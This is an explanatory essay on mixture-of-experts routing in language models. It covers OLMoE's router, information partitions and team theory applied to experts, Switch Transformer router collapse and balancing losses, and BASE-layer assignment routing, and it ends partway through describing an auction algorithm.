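# Mixture-of-experts routing as a partition of information among experts

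## The mixture-of-experts layer and the meaning of private information

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. In a language model, the pieces of input are tokens (words or parts of words), and a small learned component, the router, picks the experts for each token. Because each token uses only a fraction of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), engineers can add parameters without a matching increase in computation per token. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, call mixture-of-experts a standard architecture for large language models.

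Each expert computes only on the tokens that the router sends to it and learns from those tokens alone, so no expert processes all the data. Game theory has terms for situations in which different parties hold different information. In those terms, an expert that alone has processed a certain kind of text would seem to hold private information about that text. Alternatively, routing can be described as an allocation problem, in which the router assigns tokens to limited computing capacity inside a system that trains toward one objective. Choosing between the two descriptions requires an exact account of what happens in the layer and exact definitions of the game-theoretic terms.

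### One token in OLMoE-1B-7B

In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) released the weights, training data, code and logs of OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model. The model has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion of them on each token. Each of its 16 layers holds 64 experts and runs 8 on every token, so the model contains 1,024 experts and each token passes through 128 of them.

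Inside the model a token takes the form of a hidden state, a vector of 2,048 numbers. Every layer changes that vector in two steps. Attention comes first and mixes in information from earlier tokens in the text. Then comes a feed-forward step, which works on each token separately. A conventional ("dense") model has a single feed-forward network there, and a mixture-of-experts model puts the router and the experts in its place. Write h for the token's hidden state after attention. The second step is then:

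- u = norm(h), which rescales the vector
- r = W u, which gives one score rᵢ for each of the 64 experts
- pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ), the softmax, which turns the 64 scores into positive weights that sum to 1
- S = the 8 experts with the highest scores
- y = h + Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(u), where the sum runs over the experts i in S

The router consists only of the matrix W, which has 64 rows of 2,048 learned numbers, one row per expert. An expert's score is the dot product of its row with the token's vector, so the score is high when the vector points in the row's direction. Each expert Eᵢ is a feed-forward network with about 6.3 million parameters that takes in the 2,048 numbers of u and returns 2,048 others. The layer multiplies each of the eight outputs by its weight, sums them, and adds the total to h. The result y is the running hidden state that the next layer receives, and it does not record which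 expert contributed which part.

Implementations differ in small ways. OLMoE takes the softmax over all 64 experts before discarding 56 of them, so the remaining eight weights sum to less than 1. In *Variational Inference, Entropy, and Orthogonality* (Su and Liu, 2026), the softmax covers only the selected experts, so their weights sum to exactly 1. This difference changes the size of the layer's contribution but not which experts are selected. OLMoE is also "dropless", so every token gets its eight experts no matter how many other tokens are routed to the same ones.

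Training adjusts the router and the experts together, by gradient descent on one number:

L = L_CE + 0.01 · L_LB + 0.001 · L_RZ

The first term measures how badly the model predicted the next token. The second is the balancing loss, which penalizes uneven load to guard against router collapse. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (Kiselev, 2026) describes this collapse as the router systematically selecting a small group of experts and leaving the rest almost inactive. The third term discourages very large router scores, which can make training unstable. When the model makes an error on a token, each selected expert receives a correction proportional to its weight pᵢ on that token, and experts outside the selected eight receive none. If load were perfectly even, each expert would learn from one token in eight, or about 640 billion of the 5.1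 trillion tokens on which Muennighoff and colleagues trained the model.

The design goes back to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton, 1991), which introduced a procedure for training separate networks to handle different subsets of the training cases. It was meant to reduce interference, since a single network that learns several subtasks tends to disturb one while it learns another. A gating network, the ancestor of the router, assigned each case to one or a few experts, and errors changed the weights of only those experts and the gate. All experts received the same input. Jacobs and colleagues rejected an error function that blends the experts' outputs, because each expert must then cancel the error left by the others, and chose one that requires each expert to produce the whole answer alone. They described the change as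 encouraging experts "to compete rather than cooperate". OLMoE's weighted sum is closer to the blend they rejected, and its hard cut to eight experts keeps the number of active ones small. "Compete" here describes how the terms of one error function interact, and the gate and the experts are all trained to reduce that same function.

### Information, types and teams

In game theory, an information partition groups the possible states of the world into sets, where a player can tell apart states in different sets but not states in the same set. Someone who learns only whether a die came up odd or even has a partition of two sets with three faces each. The player knows a fact when it holds in every state of the set containing the true state. Robert Aumann's work on common knowledge in the 1970s made this the usual formalism.

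Private information is something that one player knows and others do not, and that can affect the player's choices. The last condition matters because other players have no reason to wonder whether a player knows a fact that can never change how the player acts. Private information about the player itself, such as its costs or abilities, is called a type, a term from John Harsanyi's papers of the late 1960s. In an auction for a painting, a bidder's type is what the painting is worth to that bidder. As *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) notes, mechanism design (the study of rules that get people to reveal such information) assumes that participants know their type and can communicate it if they choose. Because communicating is a choice, participants can also withhold or misreport their type.

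These definitions do not involve a conflict of interest. Economists explicitly separated private information from conflict of interest in the theory of teams. Marschak (1955) began this theory in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* as a first step toward a scientific analysis of organizations, and later developed it in a book with Roy Radner. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a group of decision makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may base them on different information. Team theory studies who should decide what, who should learn what, and which decision rules are efficient given those assignments. Radner places it between the theory of individual decisions under uncertainty and game theory.

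The distinctions a player can make and the outcomes the player wants are separate parts of a model, and either can vary while the other stays fixed. A ship's lookout can see the reef and the engineer below deck can see the pressure gauge. Each has information that the other lacks, but both want the ship to stay afloat, and neither could gain by keeping quiet. If communication took no time or effort, they would tell each other everything. The difficulty of communicating can still do harm. Park and colleagues measured this harm in teams of language-model agents by taking facts that were each necessary for a correct decision and distributing them among several agents instead of giving them all to one. Across eight models and twelve collections of legal, financial, medical and software documents, the success rate fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points, although the team shared a single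 payoff. The agents were separate participants that exchanged written messages, which makes them very different from experts in one layer, but the experiment still shows that scattered information can do harm without any conflict of interest.

A team can also do badly when its members have all the relevant information. *Deep Teams* (Arabneydi and Aghdam, 2019) gives an example in which two members each choose a number that is zero or greater, and they share a cost equal to the larger number. If both have chosen 5, neither can lower the cost by changing only their own number, yet the best outcome is for both to choose 0. The example does not transfer directly to training, because gradient descent moves all of a model's weights at once, but it does show that a bad division of work among experts is not evidence that they have conflicting objectives.

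Team theory has treated allocation problems from early on, so the two descriptions of routing overlap more than they first seem to. An allocation problem asks how to assign limited capacity to competing uses so as to maximize a total. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, used team theory to study how efficiently messages about prices and demands guide such an assignment when decisions must be made before the adjustment is complete. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, considered a team with many processes. Each process's output depends on the resources a central manager allots to it, a decision by its local manager, and a random parameter. In one of the two arrangements they compared, the central manager allocates on the basis of full information while each local manager acts on local information only. A mixture-of-experts layer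 roughly resembles this arrangement, with the router as the central manager and the experts as the local ones. The analogy holds only loosely, because a local manager makes decisions while an expert computes a fixed function, and because the router, unlike the fully informed central manager, scores experts without access to their weights.

### Eight inputs and four experts

Applying these definitions to experts is original analysis and should not be attributed to the works named so far. None of the definitions was written with sub-networks in mind. Here, an expert "knows" something only in the sense of the partition, meaning that different vectors reach it in different states of the world.

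The smallest useful example has eight equally likely inputs, numbered 1 to 8, and four experts, A to D. The router uses top-1 routing, so each input goes to a single expert. Inputs 1 and 2 go to A, 3 and 4 to B, 5 and 6 to C, and 7 and 8 to D. Identifying one input among eight takes 3 bits, because log₂ 8 = 3.

Expert A receives the full input when input 1 or 2 arrives. When any of the other six arrives, A receives nothing, so those six are indistinguishable to A. A's information partition is therefore {1}, {2}, {3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8}. With probability 2/8, the input is identified exactly, which provides 3 bits. With probability 6/8, A receives nothing, which narrows eight possibilities to six and provides log₂(8/6), or about 0.42 bits. The average is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 0.42, or about 1.06 bits out of 3.

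Someone who watched only the router's choices would learn which expert ran and nothing else, so they could sort the eight inputs into four pairs but couldn't tell apart the two inputs in a pair.

| Source of information | Inputs that remain indistinguishable | Average information |
|---|---|---|
| The input itself | None | 3 bits |
| The index of the chosen expert | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8} | 2 bits |
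| Whatever reaches expert A | {3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8} | about 1.06 bits |

The middle row causes some confusion because machine-learning papers also call it a "partition". Kiselev, for example, cites earlier work in which the gating network "partitions the input space among experts". That partition divides inputs among all the experts, whereas an information partition belongs to one player and includes the states in which that player is idle.

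Mutual information puts a number on the middle row for any router. Let X be the input and T the chosen expert. Then

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X)

where H(T) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which expert will run, and H(T|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. In the example H(T) is log₂ 4 = 2, H(T|X) is 0 because the router is deterministic, and the mutual information is 2 bits. It would be 0 if the router picked an expert at random each time, since T would then have nothing to do with X. It would also be 0 if the router sent all eight inputs to A. In that last case A's own partition becomes perfect, with eight single inputs and 3 full bits, and the other three experts learn nothing ever. So the mutual information can vanish at the very moment when one expert receives everything.

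Su and Liu point out that this quantity cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of experts, which is 6 bits for a single expert index in OLMoE. They also derive a lower bound for top-k routing, assuming that a single expert is drawn in proportion to the selected weights and that all experts are drawn equally often. For 64 experts with 8 active, the bound is log₂ 64 − log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The full set of eight active experts can carry more, since there are about 4.4 billion such sets, but still only around 32 bits about a vector of 2,048 numbers.

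Researchers disagree on whether a high I(X;T) is good. Su and Liu treat maximizing mutual information as the core goal of routing. Deylam Salehi and Khalesi (2026), in *Expert Routing for Communication-Efficient MoE via Finite Expert Banks*, treat it as something to keep low, because they have in mind systems that must send routing decisions over limited channels. They took 25 small classifiers of handwritten digits and computed the routing with the fewest errors for each permitted level of I(X;T). With no information permitted, every image went to the classifier with the best average record. With enough permitted, each image went to the classifier that did best on it. I(X;T) measures only how finely a router divides the inputs, so any fixed division of the eight inputs into four pairs scores 2 bits, even one chosen at random.

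Deylam Salehi and Khalesi describe I(X;T) as the routing information available to the selected expert. That description is misleading here, because the selected expert in their formulas computes on X itself, as does an expert in OLMoE. The 2 bits are what an outsider could infer about X from the choice of expert. Wang and colleagues mention security research that treats patterns of expert use as a side channel through which information about a user's query can leak. That research concerns protecting the user's text from an eavesdropper, so it doesn't support the idea that information is private to individual experts.

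In the example, expert A cannot distinguish inputs 3 to 8 from one another, but it does not run on those inputs and adds nothing to the layer's output. When A does run, it receives the complete input. An expert therefore lacks information only about inputs it does not process. Card games are interesting because players, unlike experts, must act without information they lack, betting without seeing the other hands.

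Raising the number of active experts does not change this. Suppose each of the eight inputs goes to two experts and each expert handles four inputs. Each expert's partition then has four single inputs and one set of four, which provides 2 bits of information on average, and the two experts active on an input have identical information about it. In OLMoE, all eight active experts receive the same vector u. The router's scores are also a function of u, so the selection gives no active expert information, in the partition sense, that another lacks. An expert may ignore most of u, but that depends on its weights, not on the information it receives.

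### What remains unequal

In a sentence of twenty tokens, an OLMoE expert with an average load runs on two or three and never receives the vectors of the rest at that layer. It can still receive some information about earlier tokens, because attention has already passed information between tokens. Wang and colleagues note that a token's hidden state depends on both the token and its context, and that context counts for more in deeper layers. An expert that runs on the last word of a sentence therefore receives some information about the earlier words. Experts also have no separate storage for their results, which go into the running hidden state, where the next layer's attention can pass them on to later tokens.

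Training data creates a more durable difference. Two experts in the same layer may have learned from almost entirely separate tokens, and nothing in the forward pass evens that out. Experts still influence each other's training, because the correction each one receives depends on the final error, which depends on what the other seven active experts and all the later layers did with the same token.

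The expert's weights are what remains of that history. No other expert computes with them, and the router does not use them when it assigns scores. If a skill is stored only in one expert's 6.3 million weights, then in a fair sense only that expert has it. Such a skill is the closest thing in the layer to a type, a private fact about a player's own abilities.

An expert does not choose its output the way a bidder chooses a bid. A bidder who values a painting at a thousand dollars can bid eight hundred, but an expert in a trained model is a fixed function that returns one output for a given vector u. Gradient descent changes that function during training to reduce the single loss L that the router and all 1,024 experts share. The terms of L can conflict (a more even load may reduce prediction accuracy), but this is a trade-off within one objective and gives no expert a payoff of its own. The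 weights can still be called a type, as long as the word is not taken to imply strategy.

These conclusions hold for a layer built and trained like OLMoE's. Other designs differ in whether tokens choose experts or experts choose tokens, what information the router uses, or who owns the data used to train an expert. Any of these differences could change the conclusions, so there are four questions to ask about each design.

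1. What does each expert see? The answer should say which tokens reach it and in what form, when the model runs and also during training.
2. What does only that expert know? Something counts if neither the other experts nor the router has access to it at the moment when it would matter.
3. Do interests differ? Talk of competition or bidding does not settle this. One has to find separate objectives, or separate owners.
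4. Could the expert withhold or misreport anything? For that it would need at least two possible outputs or reports for the same input, and something would have to select between them for the sake of a payoff.

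## The Switch Transformer: router collapse and the balancing loss

The Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts language model that William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Noam Shazeer of Google presented in *Switch Transformers* (2021). It uses top-1 routing, which sends each token to one expert per layer, and its largest version has about 1.6 trillion parameters. Earlier sparse models sent each token to at least two experts, partly because their designers expected a router could not learn without comparing two outputs. With only one expert learning from each token, router collapse becomes a serious risk. Fedus and colleagues countered it with a balancing loss that many later models adopted. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (Omi, Sen and Farhadi, 2025) lists OLMoE, DeepSeekMoE and DeepSeek-V3 among them.

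### How a small advantage grows

Suppose the router has picked expert i for a token. The layer's output is then y = h + pᵢ Eᵢ(u), as in OLMoE but with one term in the sum. Write g for the gradient of the training loss with respect to y. One step of gradient descent pushes the router's scores in these proportions:

- the chosen expert's score rᵢ moves by −pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) g·Eᵢ(u)
- every other score rⱼ moves by +pᵢ pⱼ g·Eᵢ(u)

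If the expert's output lowers the loss, g·Eᵢ(u) is negative, so the chosen expert's score rises and all the others fall. The outputs of the other experts appear nowhere in these formulas, because the layer never computed them. A feedback loop can start from here:

1. All experts begin with random weights and similar scores. By chance, expert A gets a few more tokens or returns slightly more useful outputs.
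2. A receives more gradient than the others, since an expert learns only from the tokens it processes.
3. A's outputs improve and lower the loss more often.
4. The router raises A's score, both on these tokens and on any others whose vectors point in a similar direction, and A gets still more tokens.

A harmful output instead lowers the chosen expert's score and raises the others, so not every token reinforces the loop. The loop takes hold when one expert is the better choice for nearly all tokens. This can easily happen early in training, when even a roughly trained expert does better than one with random weights.

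In two language models with 32 experts per layer, Omi and colleagues counted how many different experts ran at least once on 77 million validation tokens. Without balancing, the count fell during training, while the balanced versions kept every expert in use. The researchers stopped the unbalanced runs early, so the experiment does not show how far the count would have fallen.

### When the data have clusters

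An expert's early advantage may cover only part of the data. If expert A is ahead on computer code and expert B on French, amplifying both advantages divides the work sensibly. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* that such a division can arise from random starting weights.

Chen and colleagues used an artificial task in which inputs fall into several clusters and each input is a set of patches. One patch carries the label in a form specific to the cluster, and another identifies the cluster. A third looks like the label patch of some other cluster but has a random sign, and the remaining patches are noise. Only the cluster patch indicates which of the two label-like patches carries the true label. When the misleading patch is as strong as the real one, any single network that applies one function to every patch and adds up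 the results misclassifies at least one in eight inputs. Chen and colleagues proved that a mixture of nonlinear experts with top-1 routing reaches almost zero error.

The division begins in the experts. Random initial weights leave each expert slightly better aligned with one cluster's label than with the others. The experts cube their inputs, so an alignment x grows at a rate proportional to x². Under dx/dt = x², an alignment that starts at 0.10 reaches 1 by time 9, while one that starts at 0.08 reaches only 0.29, so the ratio between them grows from 1.25 to 3.5. Meanwhile, the router distributes inputs almost at random, because its weights start at zero and training adds noise to its scores. Once the experts differ, the router learns to recognize the cluster patches and sends each cluster to experts that handle it well.

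This is the same kind of amplification as in router collapse, but load plays no part in it. Chen and colleagues removed the load feedback by rescaling every expert's gradient to the same size, so an expert with few tokens learns as fast as one with many. Their proof shows that small early advantages can produce a useful division when the data have clusters. It does not settle whether the full loop, in which busy experts learn faster, would produce the same division.

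In their experiments with four clusters and eight experts, the mixture classified 99.5 percent of test inputs correctly, against 79.5 percent for a single nonlinear network of the same total size. In one run that reached 100 percent, each expert received about 2,000 of the 16,000 inputs at the start. By the end, four experts each received a whole cluster of about 4,000 inputs and the other four received none, without any loss of accuracy. (The proof predicts that experts suited to the same cluster will share it almost equally, but it holds only in a limit of high dimension, and this run used 50 dimensions.) Kiselev makes a related point about a model with two experts for handwritten digits. If the experts are wide enough, one can do the whole task, and collapse hardly matters.

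On real images, the benefit of a mixture depended on the task. Chen and colleagues found no gain in classifying CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the task was to detect whether a photograph had been rotated, a mixture of ResNet18 networks reached 92.6 percent accuracy, against 88.2 for a single network. They attribute the difference to the cluster structure of the rotation task, in which the ten classes can serve as clusters unrelated to the answer.

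Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, extended the analysis from classification to predicting a number. In their task, each cluster has its own function, and the clusters also share a function whose sign differs between them, so its contributions cancel on average. A single network receives cancelling gradients, and its neurons never align with the shared function better than random ones would. A mixture that separates the clusters avoids the cancellation. Here too the proof excludes a joint loop, because training runs in separate phases, first the experts, then the router, then the experts again from fresh random weights. They also found that the router needs a long preliminary phase, since its gradient contains no useful signal until the experts have begun to differ.

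### Representation collapse

Representation collapse is a different failure from router collapse, despite the similar name. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, argued that learned routing pulls the hidden states of tokens together around the experts that process them. A token's hidden state affects the loss partly through the router's scores, which are dot products of the hidden state with the router's rows. Leaving aside the rescaling step, the gradient that reaches the hidden state along this path is a weighted sum of those rows. In a layer of OLMoE's size, it can push a vector of 2,048 numbers only within the 64 dimensions that the 64 rows span. Over many steps, the hidden states of tokens that go to the same expert drift toward a common centre. Chi and colleagues weakened the effect by computing the scores in a low-dimensional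 space, with all vectors scaled to unit length, and tested the change in multilingual language models.

Counting the tokens sent to each expert reveals router collapse but not representation collapse, which shows up in the vectors. A layer could send a quarter of its tokens to each of four experts even as the vectors within each quarter became nearly identical. Representation collapse gives every expert less information about the token, while router collapse leaves the vectors intact but concentrates them on a few experts.

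### The loss for four experts

The Switch Transformer's balancing loss for one layer is

L_balance = α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

where the sum runs over the experts and

- N is the number of experts in the layer
- fᵢ is the fraction of the batch's tokens that the router sends to expert i
- Pᵢ is the probability pᵢ that the router assigns to expert i, averaged over the batch
- α sets the weight of the balancing loss against prediction error; Fedus and colleagues chose 0.01.

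For four experts, with average probabilities equal to the loads, the values are:

| Load of the four experts | Σ fᵢPᵢ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 percent | 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 | 1 α |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 percent | 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52 | 2.08 α |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 percent | 1 | 4 α |

The factor N keeps the loss at α when the load is balanced, however many experts the layer has. The formula multiplies fᵢ by Pᵢ because fᵢ is based on a count, which has no gradient. A tiny change in a score usually leaves fᵢ unchanged, while Pᵢ changes smoothly. Gradient descent treats fᵢ as a constant, so the gradient of the loss with respect to each Pᵢ is αNfᵢ. With four experts at loads of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, that is 2.8α for the busy expert and 0.4α for each of the others. The router's probabilities sum to 1, so lowering the busy expert's probability raises the total for the others.

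The loss value is a less reliable sign of balance than the table suggests. Suppose the router assigns 0.28 to expert A and 0.24 to each of the others on every token. All tokens then go to A, but the loss is only 4 × 1 × 0.28 × α = 1.12α, close to the balanced value. The gradient still pushes down only A's score, and a small drop would send tokens to the other experts, so training can correct the imbalance despite the low loss.

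The formula also has no term for the content of the tokens, so assigning them to experts at random satisfies it as well as dividing them by subject does. Any useful division has to come from minimizing the prediction error, and the balancing loss can interfere with this.

### Capacity and dropped tokens

Fedus and colleagues also put a hard limit on load. Their hardware reserves memory and computation in blocks of fixed size before the router has chosen, so each expert has a fixed number of places, its capacity:

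capacity = (tokens in the batch ÷ number of experts) × capacity factor

With 800 tokens, four experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can process up to 250 tokens. An even split sends 200 to each expert, leaving room for 50 more. If the router instead sends 70 percent of the tokens to expert A and 10 percent to each of the others, expert A receives 560 tokens and processes 250. The layer drops the other 310, almost two fifths of the batch, while the other three experts have room for 510 more tokens in total.

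A dropped token stays in the text but skips the expert step, so it continues to the next layer with y = h. With the balancing loss in place, Fedus and colleagues typically saw fewer than 1 percent of tokens dropped. A larger capacity factor reduces drops but wastes computation on empty places. OLMoE's dropless routing avoids the problem, though its busiest experts still take longer than the rest.

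Expert capacity intensifies the effects of the feedback loop on both popular and idle experts. It stops a popular expert from learning from every token the router sends it, but the surplus tokens don't go to idle experts, which still receive tokens only when the router chooses them.

### Two dynamical models of collapse and recovery

Two papers from 2026 treat routing as a dynamical system to find out when an uneven load sustains itself and how an underused expert comes into use again.

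Kiselev reduces the loop to two experts with one score each. Every time the router selects an expert, that expert's score goes up by an amount proportional to a. All scores decay at a rate γ. The router chooses at random with softmax probabilities at temperature T, and a lower temperature turns the same gap in scores into a more lopsided choice. The average motion of the gap y between the two scores is

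dy/dt = a tanh(y/2T) − γy + b

where tanh(y/2T) is the difference between the two loads and b is any built-in preference for one expert. When b is zero and y is small, the first term is about (a/2T)y, so the feedback outruns the decay once a exceeds 2γT. Below that threshold imbalances die out. Above it the even split is unstable, and the system settles into one of two lopsided states. With γ = T = 1 the threshold is 2, and at a = 3 the stable loads are about 93 and 7 percent. For N experts, the even split loses stability at a = NγT, though Kiselev does not work out what follows it.

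Above the threshold, the outcome also depends on history. At a = 4, a router that has settled on one expert stays there until the built-in preference for the other exceeds about 1.07, so removing the original cause of the imbalance is not enough to undo it. If a balancing mechanism lowers the score of an overloaded expert with strength ρ, the effective feedback falls from a to a − ρ, and a large enough ρ eliminates the lopsided states.

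The model's main weakness is that it raises an expert's score every time the expert is selected, regardless of how useful the output was. It also leaves out the data and the expert weights. Simulations of the same rule on batches of tokens roughly reproduced the threshold and the dependence on history, which mostly confirms that the mathematics describes the rule. Kiselev also trained very small two-expert networks on an artificial regression task and on handwritten digits. Adding a constant preference to the router produced collapse and larger errors, and a balancing penalty reduced both. With hard top-1 selection, some experts became almost impossible to revive, which the smooth equation does not predict. Kiselev presents the result as one local mechanism and did not test it on a language model.

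Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied recovery. They derive no threshold for collapse. In their equations every expert contributes to the output in proportion to its probability, and all of them serve a common target. With two experts, if shifting weight to the neglected one would reduce the error by a steady margin Δ, its probability p follows

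dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²Δ

The factor p² makes recovery slow because softmax weakens the signal twice, once when the error changes the scores and again when the scores change the probabilities. With Δ = 1, rising from 1 percent to one half takes about 54 units of time, and starting from 0.1 percent takes about 506. With more than two experts, recovery can be far quicker if the router has put its larger weights on the worse of the remaining experts. The time then grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

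Xu and colleagues also proved that, as long as the experts keep learning at any positive rate, every expert's probability converges to a value above zero. This guarantee is limited in practice because that value may be tiny, and top-k selection can then leave the expert with no tokens. They also point out that each token's probability can concentrate on a single expert while the totals across experts stay even, because different tokens concentrate on different experts. Their analysis applies to this concentration on individual tokens, which a balancing loss does not detect.

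Xu and colleagues tested part of the theory on a six-layer language model with eight experts per layer, top-2 routing and no balancing loss, trained on news articles. In each middle layer they suppressed one expert until its average probability was between 0.5 and 4 percent, then tracked its return to 5 percent over 1,024 training steps. In half of the paired runs, they removed the difference between the router gradients of the suppressed expert and the busiest other expert on one class of article. Average recovery time, counting unfinished recoveries as 1,024 steps, rose from 796 to 840 steps, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 31 to 58 steps for the increase. With a capacity limit, the increase was 59 steps. So part of the recovery came from text on which the router gradient differed between the two experts. The effect is modest, and they did not compare it with the effect of removing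 an equally large but arbitrary piece of gradient.

### The price of an even load

Engineers want an even load so that every expert gets enough training and no processor has to wait for another. The training requirement is fairly loose and applies to the run as a whole. In OLMoE, an expert with a tenth of the average load would still learn from about 64 billion tokens. The hardware requirement applies at every step, because experts usually sit on different processors and the layer finishes only when the busiest one does. If expert A in the earlier example had no capacity limit, its 560 tokens would take 2.8 times as long as the 200 it would get under an even load.

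Operators can also balance the load on hardware without changing the router's choices. They can copy a busy expert or move experts between devices, as Li (2026) notes in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, a survey compiled with help from an AI coding tool. An overworked processor therefore doesn't prove that the routing is bad, and experts may have learned similar things even when the processors are evenly used.

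*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the usual implementation of the Switch loss pushes the router to use all experts nearly equally on each short stretch of text, which neither purpose requires. In large training runs, each processor computes the loss on its own small share of the batch, often only a few sequences. Suppose one processor has a file of code and another a novel, and the router sends code evenly to experts A and B and prose evenly to C and D. On each processor, two experts get 50 percent of the load each and the other two get none, so the loss is 2α. Across both processors, each expert gets 25 percent, and the loss is α. The local calculation therefore penalizes a clean division by subject as an imbalance and pushes code toward the prose experts.

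Qiu and colleagues had the processors share their token counts before computing the loss. This adds little communication because the loss is linear in Pᵢ, so the processors only need to exchange the fᵢ, one number per expert. The researchers trained models of up to 42.8 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. Balancing over the whole batch improved the models' predictions and their results on other tests, and the experts differed more in the kinds of text they received. According to Li, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B uses whole-batch balancing.

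Omi and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the balancing loss's drawback. Early in training, hidden states change quickly, and when the router's probabilities are nearly uniform, a small change can send a token to another expert. Similar tokens then pass through many experts, which learn the same things. Their alternative, SimBal, replaces the load term with a penalty that pushes the router's rows toward unit length and right angles to one another. Such a router tends to give similar scores to similar tokens. They compared SimBal with the Switch loss by training models with 627 million parameters on 19.9 billion tokens and models with 3.14 billion parameters on 78.6 billion tokens. Each layer had 32 experts and used 4 per token.

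| | Switch loss | SimBal |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, smaller model | 14.09 | 13.69 |
| Perplexity, larger model | 8.52 | 8.30 |
| Expert similarity, smaller model | 0.0255 | 0.0044 |
| Expert similarity, larger model | 0.0241 | 0.0028 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. SimBal reached the Switch loss's final performance with about 36 percent fewer tokens, and it kept all the experts in use. The evidence on redundancy is weaker than the evidence on perplexity. Expert similarity is the average cosine between the outputs of all pairs of experts on the same tokens, taken from the layer where it is lowest. A cosine of 0.0255 corresponds to an angle of about 88.5 degrees, so by this measure the supposedly redundant experts already return nearly unrelated outputs. Computing the measure also requires running experts on tokens that the router would never send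 them. Omi and colleagues mainly checked whether each expert ran at all, so their results are better evidence about keeping experts trained than about keeping processors evenly busy.

Another comparison in the same study bears on Qiu and colleagues' argument. With a load bias in place of the Switch loss, the smaller model reached a perplexity of 13.71 and used about half of its experts in an average sequence. Adding the Switch loss made the model use nearly all its experts in every sequence and worsened the perplexity to 14.15. That fits the view that balancing within short texts harms performance. However, SimBal also used every expert in an average sequence and did slightly better than the load bias alone, so variety within a sequence cannot fully explain the harm. Sending similar tokens to different experts is the more likely cause, though the study reports only one perplexity per configuration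 and gives no margin of error.

### What a starved expert lacks

As in OLMoE, an expert in the Switch Transformer receives the full vector of each token it processes and no part of any other token's vector. Because each expert has a limited capacity, whether it processes a token also depends on how many other tokens the router has sent it. A starved expert may receive no tokens, in which case its information partition is a single set containing every input.

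The starved expert formally has no information, but giving it more at inference would not help. Given a token's vector, it would immediately return something close to the output of random weights. To do better, it would first need long training on tokens that the router sent to other experts, so its deficit results from how the router allocated tokens. It also has nothing unique to contribute, since its weights have stored no skill that the other experts lack.

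The answers about interests and withholding are the same as for OLMoE. The balancing loss does not change them, because it does not reward a neglected expert. A full expert leaves tokens unprocessed because it has reached a limit determined by a number that engineers set in advance, not because it is refusing work.

Router training still lacks some information. The gradient that adjusts the router's scores depends on the chosen expert's output but not on what the other experts would have returned. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, by analogy with a gambler who learns the payoff only of the slot machine just played. A neglected expert might do well on a token, or soon learn to, and training would never detect it. This information isn't stored in the neglected expert either, because its output for that token was never computed. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the scores during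 training, which sends some tokens to experts that the router would otherwise pass over. This supplies the missing information but makes some outputs worse.

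## BASE layers and DeepSeek-V3: routing as an assignment problem

A balancing loss pushes the load toward an even split without guaranteeing one, and a capacity limit can drop tokens while other experts still have room. *BASE Layers* (Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) tries to avoid both by assigning all the tokens in a batch together, so that every expert receives exactly the same number. This makes routing literally an allocation problem. It also brings in auctions and prices, which economists often study as ways of dealing with private information.

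### The best balanced assignment

Each expert in a BASE layer has a learned vector w, which scores tokens the same way as a row of OLMoE's router. Given T tokens and E experts, the program looks for an assignment that gives every expert T/E tokens and has the highest total score. This is called a linear assignment problem.

Suppose there are four tokens and two experts, A and B, with room for two tokens each:

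| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Score for B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A minus B | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

If every token goes to the expert with the higher score, A gets tokens 1, 2 and 3, and the total is 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14. But A has only two places, so one token has to move to B. Moving token 1 lowers the total by one, moving token 3 lowers it by two, and moving token 2 lowers it by three. The best balanced assignment therefore gives tokens 2 and 3 to A and tokens 1 and 4 to B, for a total of 13. Token 1 moves even though it has the highest score for A, because its score for B is only one point lower. If A kept its two highest-scoring tokens, 1 and 2, the total would be 12.

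Subtracting a fixed amount from all of expert A's scores leads to the same result. Subtracting 1.5, for example, leaves 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and −0.5. Each token's higher score is now for the right expert, so tokens can be routed without comparing them with one another. Any amount between 1 and 2 works.

The price also proves that 13 is the maximum for a balanced assignment. After subtracting the price from A's scores, the higher scores of the four tokens are 4, 2.5, 1.5 and 2, so no assignment can total more than 10. A balanced assignment puts two tokens on A, so the price lowers its total by exactly 3. Its original total is therefore at most 13.

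### Bids and stopping

To solve the problem for a whole batch, Lewis and colleagues adapted an auction algorithm by the mathematician Dimitri Bertsekas. It runs in parallel on graphics processors more easily than the Hungarian algorithm, an older exact method. In this auction the experts bid for tokens, so the prices belong to tokens and not to experts. A "bid" is a number that the program computes from the table of scores. All prices start at zero, and each round goes as follows:

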